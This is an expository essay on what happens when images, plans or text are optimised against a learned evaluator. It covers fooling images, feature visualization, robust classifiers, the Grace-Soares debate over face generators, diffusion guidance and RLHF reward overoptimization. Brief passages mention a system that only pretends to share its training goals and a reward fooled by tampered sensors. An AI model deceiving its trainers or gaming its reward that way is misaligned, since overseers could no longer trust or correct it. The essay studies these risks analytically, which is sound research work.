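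Some of these features are common to several networks. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet, a different design, to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, compared with the 0.1% expected from random guessing. When the search was run against an average of three designs, it still found images that scored at least 90% for 231 classes after 4,000 generations.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the result to the use of discriminative models, which learn $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given an image. Such a model has to divide the space of all possible images among its labels. The region it assigns to "cat" can be far larger than the region that contains cat photographs, and an image far from that region's boundary can score higher than any photograph. A model that also learned $p(x)$, how likely an image is to occur, could discount a high score on an unlikely image. Nguyen and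 colleagues could not test this remedy because the models of that kind available in 2014 did not scale to ImageNet.

Retraining with an extra class for fooling images failed on digits. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, yet a new search still reached a median confidence of 99.15%. On ImageNet, one round cut the median from 88.1% to 11.7%, but part of this gain came from learning to spot the style of formula-made images. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 PicBreeder pictures into the extra class, even though people could recognise what they showed. It was better at rejecting images from one search method, but the experiment doesn't measure how it would do against another.

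### What constraints add, and what they hide

Researchers also use these searches to find out what a network has learned. In *feature visualization*, they maximise the output of a neuron or group of neurons and look at the resulting picture. Olah and colleagues found that the plain method doesn't work, because starting from noise it produces fine-grained patterns that activate the neuron strongly but never occur in photographs. They relate these patterns to adversarial examples and suspect that the network's design contributes, since many layers sample their input at regular intervals, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

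The remedy is to restrict the search. *Feature Visualization* groups the restrictions by strength:

- *Frequency penalties* blur the image at each step or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. They suppress legitimate edges along with the noise.
- *Transformation robustness* shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at random before each step, so a pattern that works only at one exact position gains little.
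- *Learned priors* confine the search to images that resemble real ones, for example those that a separately trained image generator can produce. These give the most photorealistic results.

Olah and colleagues also searched over the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, rescaling the frequencies so that each carried equal energy. This slows the growth of fine patterns but doesn't prevent them, and it isn't clear whether they would return if the search ran long enough.

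The pictures show eyes, fur and wheels, but these are not necessarily what the neuron responds to most, because the restrictions exclude the patterns that an unrestricted search tends to find. A readable picture shows only what excites the neuron among permitted images. This is useful for predicting the neuron's behaviour on photographs, but is of little help in predicting its behaviour under a search without those limits. With a learned prior, it may also be unclear which parts of a picture come from the network and which from the generator.

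Even a faithful picture can mislead because it is only one example. One picture suggested that the neuron responded to the top of a dog's head. When the researchers searched for several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some of the images had no eyes, and the common element was fur texture. The neuron also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

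The restrictions may lower the score only slightly. When Nguyen and colleagues penalised large pixel values in their gradient search, the images became more recognisable and confidence still averaged 98.6%. High-scoring images with recognisable content therefore exist, but an unrestricted search tends to find unrecognisable ones first, which does not show how many of those there are.

### Measuring the set of images a network accepts

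Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, try to measure how large a set of images a network assigns to a class. They define the network's *perceptual manifold* for class $c$ as every possible image that it places in that class with more than 90% confidence:

$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}.$$

$D$ is the number of values in an image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To sample the set, they run the gradient ascent described above from a fresh noise image and stop at the first image that passes 90%. They repeat this up to a million times per class.

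They then ask in how many directions the samples vary. A statistical procedure splits the samples' total variation into $D$ perpendicular directions with variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$. The *participation ratio* counts the directions that matter:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is exactly $k$. A second estimate uses each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In high dimensions, this estimate gives only a lower bound, because a million points are far too few to fill the space.

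The first network was an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 0% under attack. The images sampled for each class had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for photographs of that class. Neighbour-based estimates of dimension were at least 500 for the sampled images and about 20 for the photographs. Most of the sampled images look like noise.

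The gap also appears in larger networks. On ImageNet, where an image has 150,528 values, a standard classifier's samples had a participation ratio above 130,000, compared with about 20 for photographs of a class. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, has no fixed classes, so the researchers accepted any image whose similarity to a given caption was at least 0.6. Photographs typically reach about 0.3 with a simple caption such as "an image of a cat", and noise reaches about 0.25. The sampled images had a ratio above 135,000 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom". The researchers also tried a meaningless string of letters as a control caption. Its ratio was indistinguishable from those of the real captions, and its samples looked like the same kind of noise.

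Salvatore and colleagues call the gap *exponential misalignment*, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. If every dimension allowed just two settings, 10 dimensions would give 1,024 images and 3,060 would give about $10^{921}$. They propose this as the origin of adversarial examples: a set that extends in almost every direction lies close to almost every image. To make the argument exact, they replace the network's set with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid and compute the expected squared distance to it from a random point:

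$$\mathbb{E}[\text{distance}^2]\approx\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\;\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R\Big\}^2.$$

The first term comes from the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. Each adds 1/6, the mean squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term is the remaining distance along the other $d$ directions, where $R$ is the ellipsoid's typical radius. For CIFAR-10 images, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

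If high dimension makes networks vulnerable, robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets. The researchers compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from the RobustBench leaderboard, and found that the participation ratio fell as accuracy under attack rose, to about 250 in the most robust networks. The squared distance from the starting noise to the accepted image rose with accuracy under attack, from near zero to about 600. On ImageNet, robust networks showed the same two trends.

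In the most robust networks, a few samples were recognisable. One network with 71.07% accuracy under attack produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from classes with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Another, with 60.04% accuracy, produced a recognisable dog and horse, from classes with ratios of around 300. A network with 43.21% accuracy produced nothing recognisable, and its ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. Most samples from even the best networks looked like noise, although 90% confidence is a demanding threshold for these networks because their confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs they classify correctly is only 60% to 70%.

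### How much the starting noise contributes

Each search starts from noise in which every pixel varies independently and by the same amount. This noise spreads evenly in all 3,072 directions, so its participation ratio is 3,072 before the network has any influence. If a tiny change is enough to reach 90% confidence, the final image is still nearly the same noise, and its measured dimension will also be close to 3,072.

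The measured values fit this explanation closely. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive how a limited sample lowers the participation ratio. When every pixel is measured, their formula becomes

$$\frac{1}{d_{\text{measured}}}\approx\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{d_{\text{true}}},$$

where $N$ is the number of samples. A million untouched noise images would therefore measure about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet. The reported figures for ordinary networks are about 3,060 and over 130,000. (CLIP's figure of over 135,000 is higher than the formula gives for a million noise images, so the match is not exact there.) *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which analyses transformer networks, warns of the same effect: evenly spread noise pulls a participation ratio towards the full dimension of the space.

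The appendices of Salvatore and colleagues support this reading. The images that ordinary networks accept have a flat frequency spectrum, which is characteristic of white noise. The appendices also show that the CIFAR-10 ratios settle down as the sample grows to a million, but that rules out only an error from having too few samples. Salvatore and colleagues do not report the participation ratio of the starting noise alone, which would be the obvious control.

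A simple calculation shows how strongly the leftover noise can affect the result. Suppose each accepted image is the starting noise plus a picture, the pictures vary in only ten equally strong directions, and their total variance is a fraction $s$ of the noise's. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the participation ratio is

$$\frac{(1+s)^2}{\dfrac{s^2}{10}+\dfrac{1+2s}{3072}}.$$

| Variance of the pictures relative to the noise | Participation ratio |
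|---|---|
| 0 | 3,072 |
| 1% | about 2,980 |
| 5% | about 1,810 |
| 20% | about 320 |
| 100% | about 40 |

The first row has no pictures. In the other rows, the pictures have the same ten dimensions and only their strength changes. A participation ratio of 250 could therefore occur if the search had drawn fairly clear pictures over noise that it never removed. The ratio might be similar if a person had been asked to stop the search as soon as a cat became visible.

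This makes the comparison with photographs unequal. Photographs are a sample of what cameras record, but people would also accept many images that no camera took, including cats drawn over static. The participation ratio describes how widely a particular search scatters its results, not the strict mathematical dimension of the set of images a network puts above 90% for a class. A network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so any image above 90% is surrounded by a small ball of images that are also above 90%. Each class's set therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions unless it is empty, however robust the network. Full dimension can't mean that each class fills most of the image space, since no image can be above 90% for two classes at once.

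This criticism applies less to the trend across the 18 networks. For the most robust ones, the squared distance between start and finish was about 600, more than the 512 that separates two unrelated noise images on average. The search had replaced much of the original image, so a low ratio there does reflect the network. But the trend is weaker evidence about causes than it appears, because accuracy under attack and the participation ratio may both measure how far an image must move before the answer changes. If small changes barely affect a network's answer, the search has to change the noise a great deal to reach 90%, and less of the noise remains.

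The distances don't depend on how dimension is interpreted. Almost any noise image is very close to an ordinary network's "cat" region and to the regions of the other nine classes. When the researchers started from photographs instead, the distances were slightly shorter and varied from network to network in the same way. To separate the set from the starting points, researchers could let the search continue at random inside the set until little of the original noise was left.

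### Recognisable images from robust classifiers

Maximising a class score can produce recognisable images rather than noise. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained a network of standard design and then maximised its class scores by gradient steps. This produced varied, detailed and mostly recognisable pictures of the requested classes. Their ImageNet network was only 45% accurate.

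Unlike Salvatore and colleagues, they fitted a normal distribution to the pixel values of each class's photographs and drew the search's starting image from it. These seeds are blurry but already have the typical colours and rough layout of the class. The search could move a total distance of at most 40, an average of about 0.10 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. The seed and the distance limit both keep the search nearer to photographs, so the experiment doesn't show that a robust classifier alone is enough to turn static into a convincing picture.

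Santurkar and colleagues scored the images with two standard measures of quality. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. On ImageNet, their images scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 332 for real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. On this measure, their images did much worse than BigGAN's, scoring 36.0 against 7.4. They attribute the disagreement to their images being, in effect, adversarial examples that also inflate the confidence of the classifier behind the Inception Score. Optimising against one network therefore made a second network's score a less reliable measure of quality, even though the images looked good to people.

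The same procedure could fill in missing parts of a photograph, sharpen a small one and turn a sketch into a realistic animal. It failed where the classifier had learned a misleading association. One network trained to tell horses from zebras appeared to associate horses with blue sky, and changing images of zebras to raise the "horse" score did not turn the zebras into horses. Adversarial training had removed the network's dependence on imperceptible patterns, but not this visible association.

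Researchers disagree about why adversarial training makes gradients meaningful to people. *MAGIC* (2022) cites two explanations. In one, the network learns more high-level features, so its computation can be run backwards to an image. In the other, training confines the gradients to directions closer to those in which real images vary. The effect also appears outside Santurkar's procedure. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used a classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step, and got better images with a robust classifier than with an ordinary one.

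### When the search changes what people see

Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's judgement, so Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used robust networks as a substitute in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They optimised images against a network and then tested whether the changes also affected people's judgements.

Participants recruited online saw one image at a time for a fifth of a second and then chose one of nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. The networks shared one design, but one had ordinary training and the others had adversarial training at different strengths. Each search could change an image by a total distance of up to 30, which is about 0.08 per pixel value, or roughly 20 of the 255 brightness steps. Random changes of that size do not affect what people report.

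Some searches aimed only to move the network away from the correct category. Changes found with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. At the largest distance, changes found with a robust network trained at a medium strength caused about 90% of people's answers to differ from the original category. Changes still had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as those of a second robust network, which had the same training but was not used in the search.

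When the search instead aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time at the same distance, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending the photograph with one from the target category had no measurable effect within that limit, so the result depends on the direction of the change, which comes from the network. The rate was similar (55%) when the search started from unrelated internet pictures, and it was 70% when the search started from uniform noise.

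That last figure seems to conflict with the static that Salvatore and colleagues found, but the experiments measured different things. Gaziv and colleagues' participants had to pick one of nine animals, so an image with a faint suggestion of a dog could count as a success even if nobody would have called it a dog unprompted. Gaziv and colleagues also report that searches from noise often failed to give convincing images for some categories. Their images had about fifty times as many pixel values as the CIFAR-10 samples, and the search for a CIFAR-10 sample ended as soon as the network reached 90%, which might leave a picture too faint to see.

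Like some of the attacked photographs that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid, these images change how people classify them as well as how the network does. This is evidence that adversarial training can bring a learned score closer to human judgement under deliberate search, at least over these distances and for nine familiar categories. However, people still chose something other than the target in about 40% of cases.

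### Maximal stimuli for neurons in the brain

Neuroscientists have run similar searches on living visual systems. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce and colleagues (2019) recorded neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a brain area that responds to objects, of macaque monkeys. They used the neurons' firing as the score and ran an evolutionary search over the images a generator could produce to find ones that raised it. Many neurons responded more strongly to the resulting images than to large collections of photographs. Some of the images resembled faces or bodies, and others were mixtures of shape, colour and texture with no obvious name.

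In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) optimised images using a network that predicts responses in V4, an earlier visual area, then showed the images to monkeys. Many of the recorded sites responded more strongly than they had to any of the natural images tested. Gaziv and colleagues also cite recordings in which monkey neurons proved unexpectedly sensitive to tiny image changes, as robust networks had predicted.

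So the strongest known stimulus for a biological neuron need not be a natural object either. But Ponce and colleagues could search only the images their generator could produce, and a learned prior limits feature visualization in the same way. We therefore can't tell from their images whether static would have excited the neurons even more.

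## Face generators and the dispute over the most face-like image

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts used image generators in an argument about whether AI systems can learn human values. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists gaps in the usual argument that AI systems more capable than people would destroy most of what people care about. One step in that argument is that human values are fragile, so a system with goals close but not identical to human values would create a future with almost no value.

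### Missing noses

The idea of fragile value comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in 2009 that leaving a single component out of a description of human values could ruin the result. If the description omitted boredom, a system might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace answers that this shows only what happens when a component is missing entirely, and that we can infer little from it about the smaller errors she expects from a system trained on a lot of data.

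Grace compares human values to the human face. A face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face at all, so faces are "fragile" in Yudkowsky's sense, yet networks that learn from photographs don't leave off noses. She shows eight unselected portraits from thispersondoesnotexist.com, which displays computer-generated faces, and says almost none of the site's faces are blatantly abnormal, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. Someone who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom, much as a child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose. Grace thinks the fragility argument made more sense when writing values down seemed closer to the plan.

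She concludes that a system which learned her values as well as networks learn faces might act on them better than she does. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to share its training goals and whose real goals could be almost anything.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, replied on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Asked what he meant, he agreed that AI systems can learn what a face is, but said that the most face-like thing they could produce would not look very human. He said this was one of many objections, another being that a system can have a concept of human values without anyone being able to aim it at that concept.

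A long exchange followed on the forum LessWrong, much of it about whether Soares had misunderstood how face generators work, and whether it mattered if he had.

### How a face generator learns

The website uses StyleGAN, a *generative adversarial network* or GAN. A GAN consists of two networks. The *generator* $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The *discriminator* $D$ receives an image and estimates the probability that it is a real photograph. In the standard version, engineers train them against each other on one objective, which the discriminator's updates raise and the generator's updates lower:

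$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

Training the generator is therefore a search against a learned evaluator. The search doesn't end in static images because the discriminator keeps learning. If the generator finds a strange image that the discriminator accepts, the discriminator then trains on that image as an example of a fake. Adversarial training of classifiers works in a similar way. One commenter predicted that the faces would become weird and inhuman if engineers stopped training the discriminator but kept training the generator.

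For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives image $x$ the score

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_G(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_G$ are the probability densities of real and generated images. An image three times as common among photographs as among generated pictures scores 0.75. If the generator were perfect, every face would score 0.5 and there would be no most face-like image to find. With an imperfect generator, the top score goes to whatever kind of photograph it neglects most. And for an image that neither source ever produces, such as most patterns of static, training puts almost no constraint on the score, so an unrestricted search could find a high one there.

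The discriminator is used only during training. The website makes each portrait by passing a fresh list of random numbers through the generator once, so Grace's eight portraits test the generator on its ordinary inputs. They provide no evidence about the discriminator's highest score, and Grace did not claim that they did.

### The most probable face, a sampled face and the highest-scoring face

One commenter thought that a machine-learning researcher would take "the faciest possible thing" to mean the face at the point of highest probability density in the generator's input space. The generator's random input numbers each follow a standard normal distribution, so the density is highest when they are all zero. The commenter gave this all-zero input to a version of StyleGAN and got an ordinary face.

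That face is not a typical sample. StyleGAN's input has 512 numbers. The distance of a random list from the all-zero point averages about $\sqrt{512}\approx 22.6$, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The density is highest at zero, but nearly all lists lie in a thin shell far away from it. (Nor is the all-zero face necessarily the most probable image, because the generator spreads some regions of its input over many different images and squeezes others into nearly identical ones.)

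Coin tosses are a simpler example. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are about $10^{28}$ sequences with 60 heads, so a person who tosses the coin 100 times will usually see about 60 heads and almost never 100. Another commenter made the same point about writing, saying that the most probable essay is a single word or, after correcting for length, the same word repeated.

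The image that maximises a classifier's score is different again, even if the classifier makes no mistakes. Suppose a single number $u$ describes how pronounced an image's facial features are. Among faces $u$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, among other images it has the same spread around −2, and the two groups are equally common. The exact probability that an image is a face is then

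$$p(\text{face}\mid u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2u+2)}}.$$

The most common kind of face, at $u=0$, gets a probability of 88%, and a face at $u=2$ gets 99.8%. At $u=10$ the probability is almost 100%, although a face that extreme would essentially never occur. The probability keeps rising with $u$ because it measures how well an image can be told apart from the alternatives, and exaggerated features make that easier. A search for the highest score would therefore produce a caricature. With a real network, the search would also exploit the errors that cause searches on ordinary classifiers to produce static.

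Several people in the exchange expected the maximum of a face discriminator to look horrifying, but the one who made the most detailed prediction had not tested it. Another suspected that an image optimised for a particular person's face-detecting circuits would look just as strange. In the closest experiment, neuroscientists ran the evolutionary search for maximal stimuli on face-selective neurons in monkeys and found images that excited the neurons about as much as faces did. Human viewers judged these images distinct from real faces. The neurons had responded more strongly to natural images that people found more face-like, but this relation did not hold for the evolved images. These results support Soares's expectation, though a single neuron detects faces much more crudely than a whole brain or a trained network.

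### Sampling with a thumb on the scale

Defenders of Grace's analogy pointed out that newer image generators are *diffusion models*, which also sample instead of maximising. To train one, engineers add noise to photographs, and a network learns to estimate the original from the noisy version. As *The geometry of diffusion guidance* (2023) explains, sampling typically starts from random noise and updates it repeatedly using the model's predictions:

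1. Fill a canvas with random noise.
2. Have the network estimate the clean picture. At first the estimate is a blur, an average of all the pictures that the noise could be hiding.
3. Move the canvas part of the way towards the estimate. Some versions also add a little fresh noise.
4. Repeat at a lower noise level until no noise is left.

The network's estimate also gives the direction in which the log-probability of the noisy image rises fastest, $\nabla_x\log p_\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. The sampler starts at a random point and follows a different gradient at each noise level, so different starts lead to different pictures rather than all leading to the most probable one. If the estimates were exact, the sampler would produce pictures with the same frequencies as in the training data.

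A user usually wants a picture of something in particular, such as a face. Bayes' rule splits the gradient for class $c$ into two parts, one from the generator and one from a classifier. *Classifier guidance* adds a weight $w$, the guidance strength:

$$\nabla_x\log p_\sigma(x)+w\,\nabla_x\log p_\sigma(c\mid x).$$

With $w=0$, the sampler ignores the class. With $w=1$, it samples ordinary members of the class. With $w>1$, it favours images that the classifier assigns to the class with especially high probability, roughly as if it sampled from a distribution proportional to $p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^w$. The match is not exact because the sampler applies the weight at every noise level, not just to finished images.

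Ho and Salimans, in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, showed how to do without the classifier. They trained a model both with and without class labels and used the difference between its two gradients:

$$\nabla_x\log p_\sigma(x)+w\,\big[\nabla_x\log p_\sigma(x\mid c)-\nabla_x\log p_\sigma(x)\big].$$

The bracketed term equals the classifier's gradient by Bayes' rule, so the two versions of the generator together act as a classifier. The method still favours easily recognised images. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) relates it to sampling from a distribution in which probabilities are raised to a power.

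The table shows how higher strengths change three quantities in the toy model of faces: the most likely value of $u$ under $p(u)\,p(\text{face}\mid u)^w$, the share of ordinary faces with features at least that pronounced, and the approximate spread of the samples.

| Guidance strength $w$ | Most likely $u$ | Share of ordinary faces at or beyond it | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
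| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 26% | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.45 | 7% | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 2.37 | 0.9% | 0.42 |

The samples become more exaggerated and more alike, but slowly, because a correct probability cannot exceed 1 and soon has little room to increase. If the guide were instead $u$ itself, which has no upper limit, a strength of 10 would put the most likely sample at $u=10$.

The loss of variety also occurs in practice. Karras, Aittala and colleagues, in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, describe classifier-free guidance as improving image quality and the match to the prompt while reducing variation. They instead use a weaker version of the same model as the point of comparison, which can improve quality without the same loss of variety.

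The claim that generators only sample is true of the face website but not quite true of the best-known image products, which use guidance to apply some optimization pressure. *Guidance* (2022) calls it an essential component of OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Google's Imagen, and *The geometry of diffusion guidance* compares the gain in quality to having ten times as many parameters. The makers of these products added guidance because plain samples weren't good enough, and the pictures improved.

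Too much guidance spoils the pictures. One defender of Grace's analogy wrote that weighting samples entirely towards the discriminative part produces garbage, while weighting them entirely towards the generator produces dull natural textures. He compared turning the guidance up too far to building a great AI system and then crippling it on purpose. Critics took this as support for Soares, because it means good pictures depend on limiting the evaluator's influence.

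The evaluator's quality also matters. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* notes that one can interpret classifier guidance as a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier. Researchers got better images when they guided a diffusion model with an adversarially trained classifier, which fits this interpretation.

### Planning by sampling

The argument about faces matters for AI risk only if AI systems could make decisions the way generators make pictures. Soares's critics thought they could. Janner and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, had built a planner of this kind. They trained a diffusion model on recorded sequences of states and actions to generate a whole plan at once by removing noise. A second network predicted how much reward a plan would earn, and its gradient guided the sampling toward plans with higher predicted reward, while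 the diffusion model kept them close to what could happen.

The argument for such a planner is that a discriminator learns the boundary between good and bad essays, which is not enough to write an essay. To produce a good one, a system has to sample from the distribution of good essays, and that also requires a model of how essays are written. On this view, asking for the essay that maximises a quality score is a poor way to get a good essay, and Soares was criticising a method that no competent engineer would use.

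Ordinary classifiers fit the description well, but adversarially trained ones weaken this argument a little, because searching for an image they score highly can turn a blurry starting image into a recognisable picture.

Supporters of planning by sampling also argued that its failures would be more a nuisance than a danger. If guidance is too strong, the plans become unrealistic, and an unrealistic plan fails when someone tries to carry it out, just as a distorted face fails to pass for a photograph. One commenter reported that turning up the discriminator in diffusion planners gives trajectories with higher utility that are less and less realistic.

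However, a plan can be realistic and still be bad. The equivalent in pictures would be asking for a happy person and getting a convincing image of a corpse. A good generator doesn't prevent this, because the plan is neither impossible nor odd. The reward network has to prevent it, and a better generator makes the reward network's mistakes more serious by turning them into plans that work.

### When the wanted result is unusual

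A critic of the face analogy accepted that guidance can keep images realistic, but argued that it does so by sacrificing quality for typicality. That matters little for faces, because nearly everyone who asks for a face wants an ordinary one, but it could be a serious problem in planning, where the most valuable plans may be unlike anything people have done before. The critic added that most good futures would probably look strange to us now.

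Some arithmetic makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose a generator produces a certain kind of bad plan very rarely, an evaluator mistakenly scores it one point above every other plan, and guidance of strength $\lambda$ multiplies each plan's probability by $e^{\lambda\times\text{score}}$. If the bad plans originally have a share $q$ of the samples, their new share is

$$\frac{q\,e^{\lambda}}{1-q+q\,e^{\lambda}}.$$

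| Strength $\lambda$ | Share if originally one in a million | Share if originally one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.015% | 0.000015% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.0022% |
| 15 | 77% | 0.33% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 33% |
| 25 | over 99.99% | 98.6% |

At low strengths the generator gives excellent protection, which the searches that break ordinary classifiers lack. But the protection grows only with the logarithm of how rare the bad plans are. Making them a thousand times rarer raises the strength that the sampler can tolerate by about 7, whatever the starting point.

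The same formula applies to a brilliant plan that deserves its extra point. If that plan is also one in a million, any guidance strong enough to find it makes the overrated plan just as common. Staying close to typical plans therefore helps to the extent that the generator assigns a higher probability to good unusual plans than to bad overrated ones. It clearly does the equivalent for pictures of faces, but it's much less clear why it would for plans to do something nobody has yet managed, since there are no recorded successes to learn from.

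One reply was that the generator can learn from its own output. A planner could try its guided plans, retrain on the results and gradually come to treat new kinds of plan as normal, much as people do. The safety of this depends on whether the evaluator also learns. If the evaluator stays fixed and each round retrains the generator on guided samples alone, the strengths of the rounds add, so three rounds at strength 5 have the same effect as one at strength 15, which in the table raises a probability of one in a million to 77%. If the evaluator also learns from how the plans turned out, each round can correct some of its mistakes, as happens with a GAN's discriminator during training. The defender who made this reply thought that training the two together would be easy and natural. But someone or something would have to recognise bad outcomes, and those outcomes would have to be mild enough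 to allow another round of training.

As a test, the same critic proposed training a diffusion model on every kind of picture except those that contain faces, then using a classifier to guide it towards faces. The critic predicted that good faces would be very fiddly or impossible to get, and that most attempts would look nightmarish.

In the formula $p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^w$, an image with $p(x)=0$ never appears at any guidance strength. A real network would not give faces a probability of exactly zero, since it would still have learned about skin, symmetry, lighting and the backs of heads. The test would measure how well the generator can make faces from that knowledge and the classifier's guidance. If it made convincing faces, that would be good evidence that guidance can produce kinds of images absent from the generator's training data. A failure would be harder to interpret because the classifier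 might be at fault, so it would be worth repeating the test with an adversarially trained classifier. The experimenters would also have to decide whether to exclude statues, dolls, masks and monkeys from the training data, since any of these would teach the generator most of what a face looks like.

### How small an error has to be

Grace asks what a utility function would look like if it were close enough to a human one for training to produce it and yet led to disaster. The answer depends on what "close" means. Let $U(s)$ be the true value of a situation $s$ and $U'(s)$ the learned estimate. Suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in any situation. If $s'$ is the situation that maximises $U'$, and $s^*$ is the one that maximises $U$, then

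$$U(s')\;\ge\;U'(s')-\varepsilon\;\ge\;U'(s^*)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;U(s^*)-2\varepsilon.$$

However hard the search, the option that maximises the learned function then scores at most $2\varepsilon$ below the best option on the true function. If Grace's small differences are of this kind, she is right that they need not be catastrophic. She suggests that one person's values might come out slightly differently after different periods of reflection, which seems to be such a case.

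Training on examples gives no such guarantee, because it limits only the average error. Grace's critics gave the example of a reward function that is right in normal situations but also gives a high score when someone has tampered with the sensors to make everything look fine. We can't tell from the face website which kind of error its generator has, because visitors see only samples. One of the critics guessed that one or two portraits in a million would look very unrealistic. Nobody would mind, since a bad portrait does no damage and the engineers can learn from it, but a planner that makes one disastrous choice in a million may not leave anyone the chance to learn.

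Faces are also unusually easy to check. People recognise them almost perfectly, so a portrait that looks right to a viewer is almost certainly a picture of a face. A plan for an economy or a new medicine can look right and be wrong, and the people who label examples of plans will label some bad ones as good. Even a network that learned their judgements as well as StyleGAN learned faces would have learned which plans look good to them, including some that are bad.

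## Language models trained against a learned reward

Chatbot developers optimise a language model against a reward model trained on people's preferences, a procedure called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

### From comparisons to a score

The language model writes two answers to a prompt $x$, and an annotator marks the better one. After collecting thousands of such comparisons, developers fit a reward model $r$, usually a language model altered to output a single number instead of the next word. They typically assume that the chance of preferring answer $y$ to answer $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

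$$P(y\succ y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

Under this assumption, an annotator picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when the scores differ by one point and 95% of the time when they differ by three. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

There are two common ways to optimise the score. Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged, while reinforcement learning changes its parameters. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$, so the new policy $\pi$ maximises

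$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the answers the new policy gives, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 3 nats means that a typical answer from the new policy is about 20 times as likely as before.

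For best-of-N there is an exact formula. Let $u$ be the share of the original model's answers that score below the winner. For a random answer, $u$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For the best of N, its density is $Nu^{N-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$. If no two answers tie, the divergence is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log N+(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

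This gives 1.4 nats for N = 10, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. Once N is large, each additional nat takes almost three times as many samples.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

Measuring how this search affects the real quality of the answers would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

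As optimization pressure increased, the gold score rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and the gold score set to zero at the start, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Broadly, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss.

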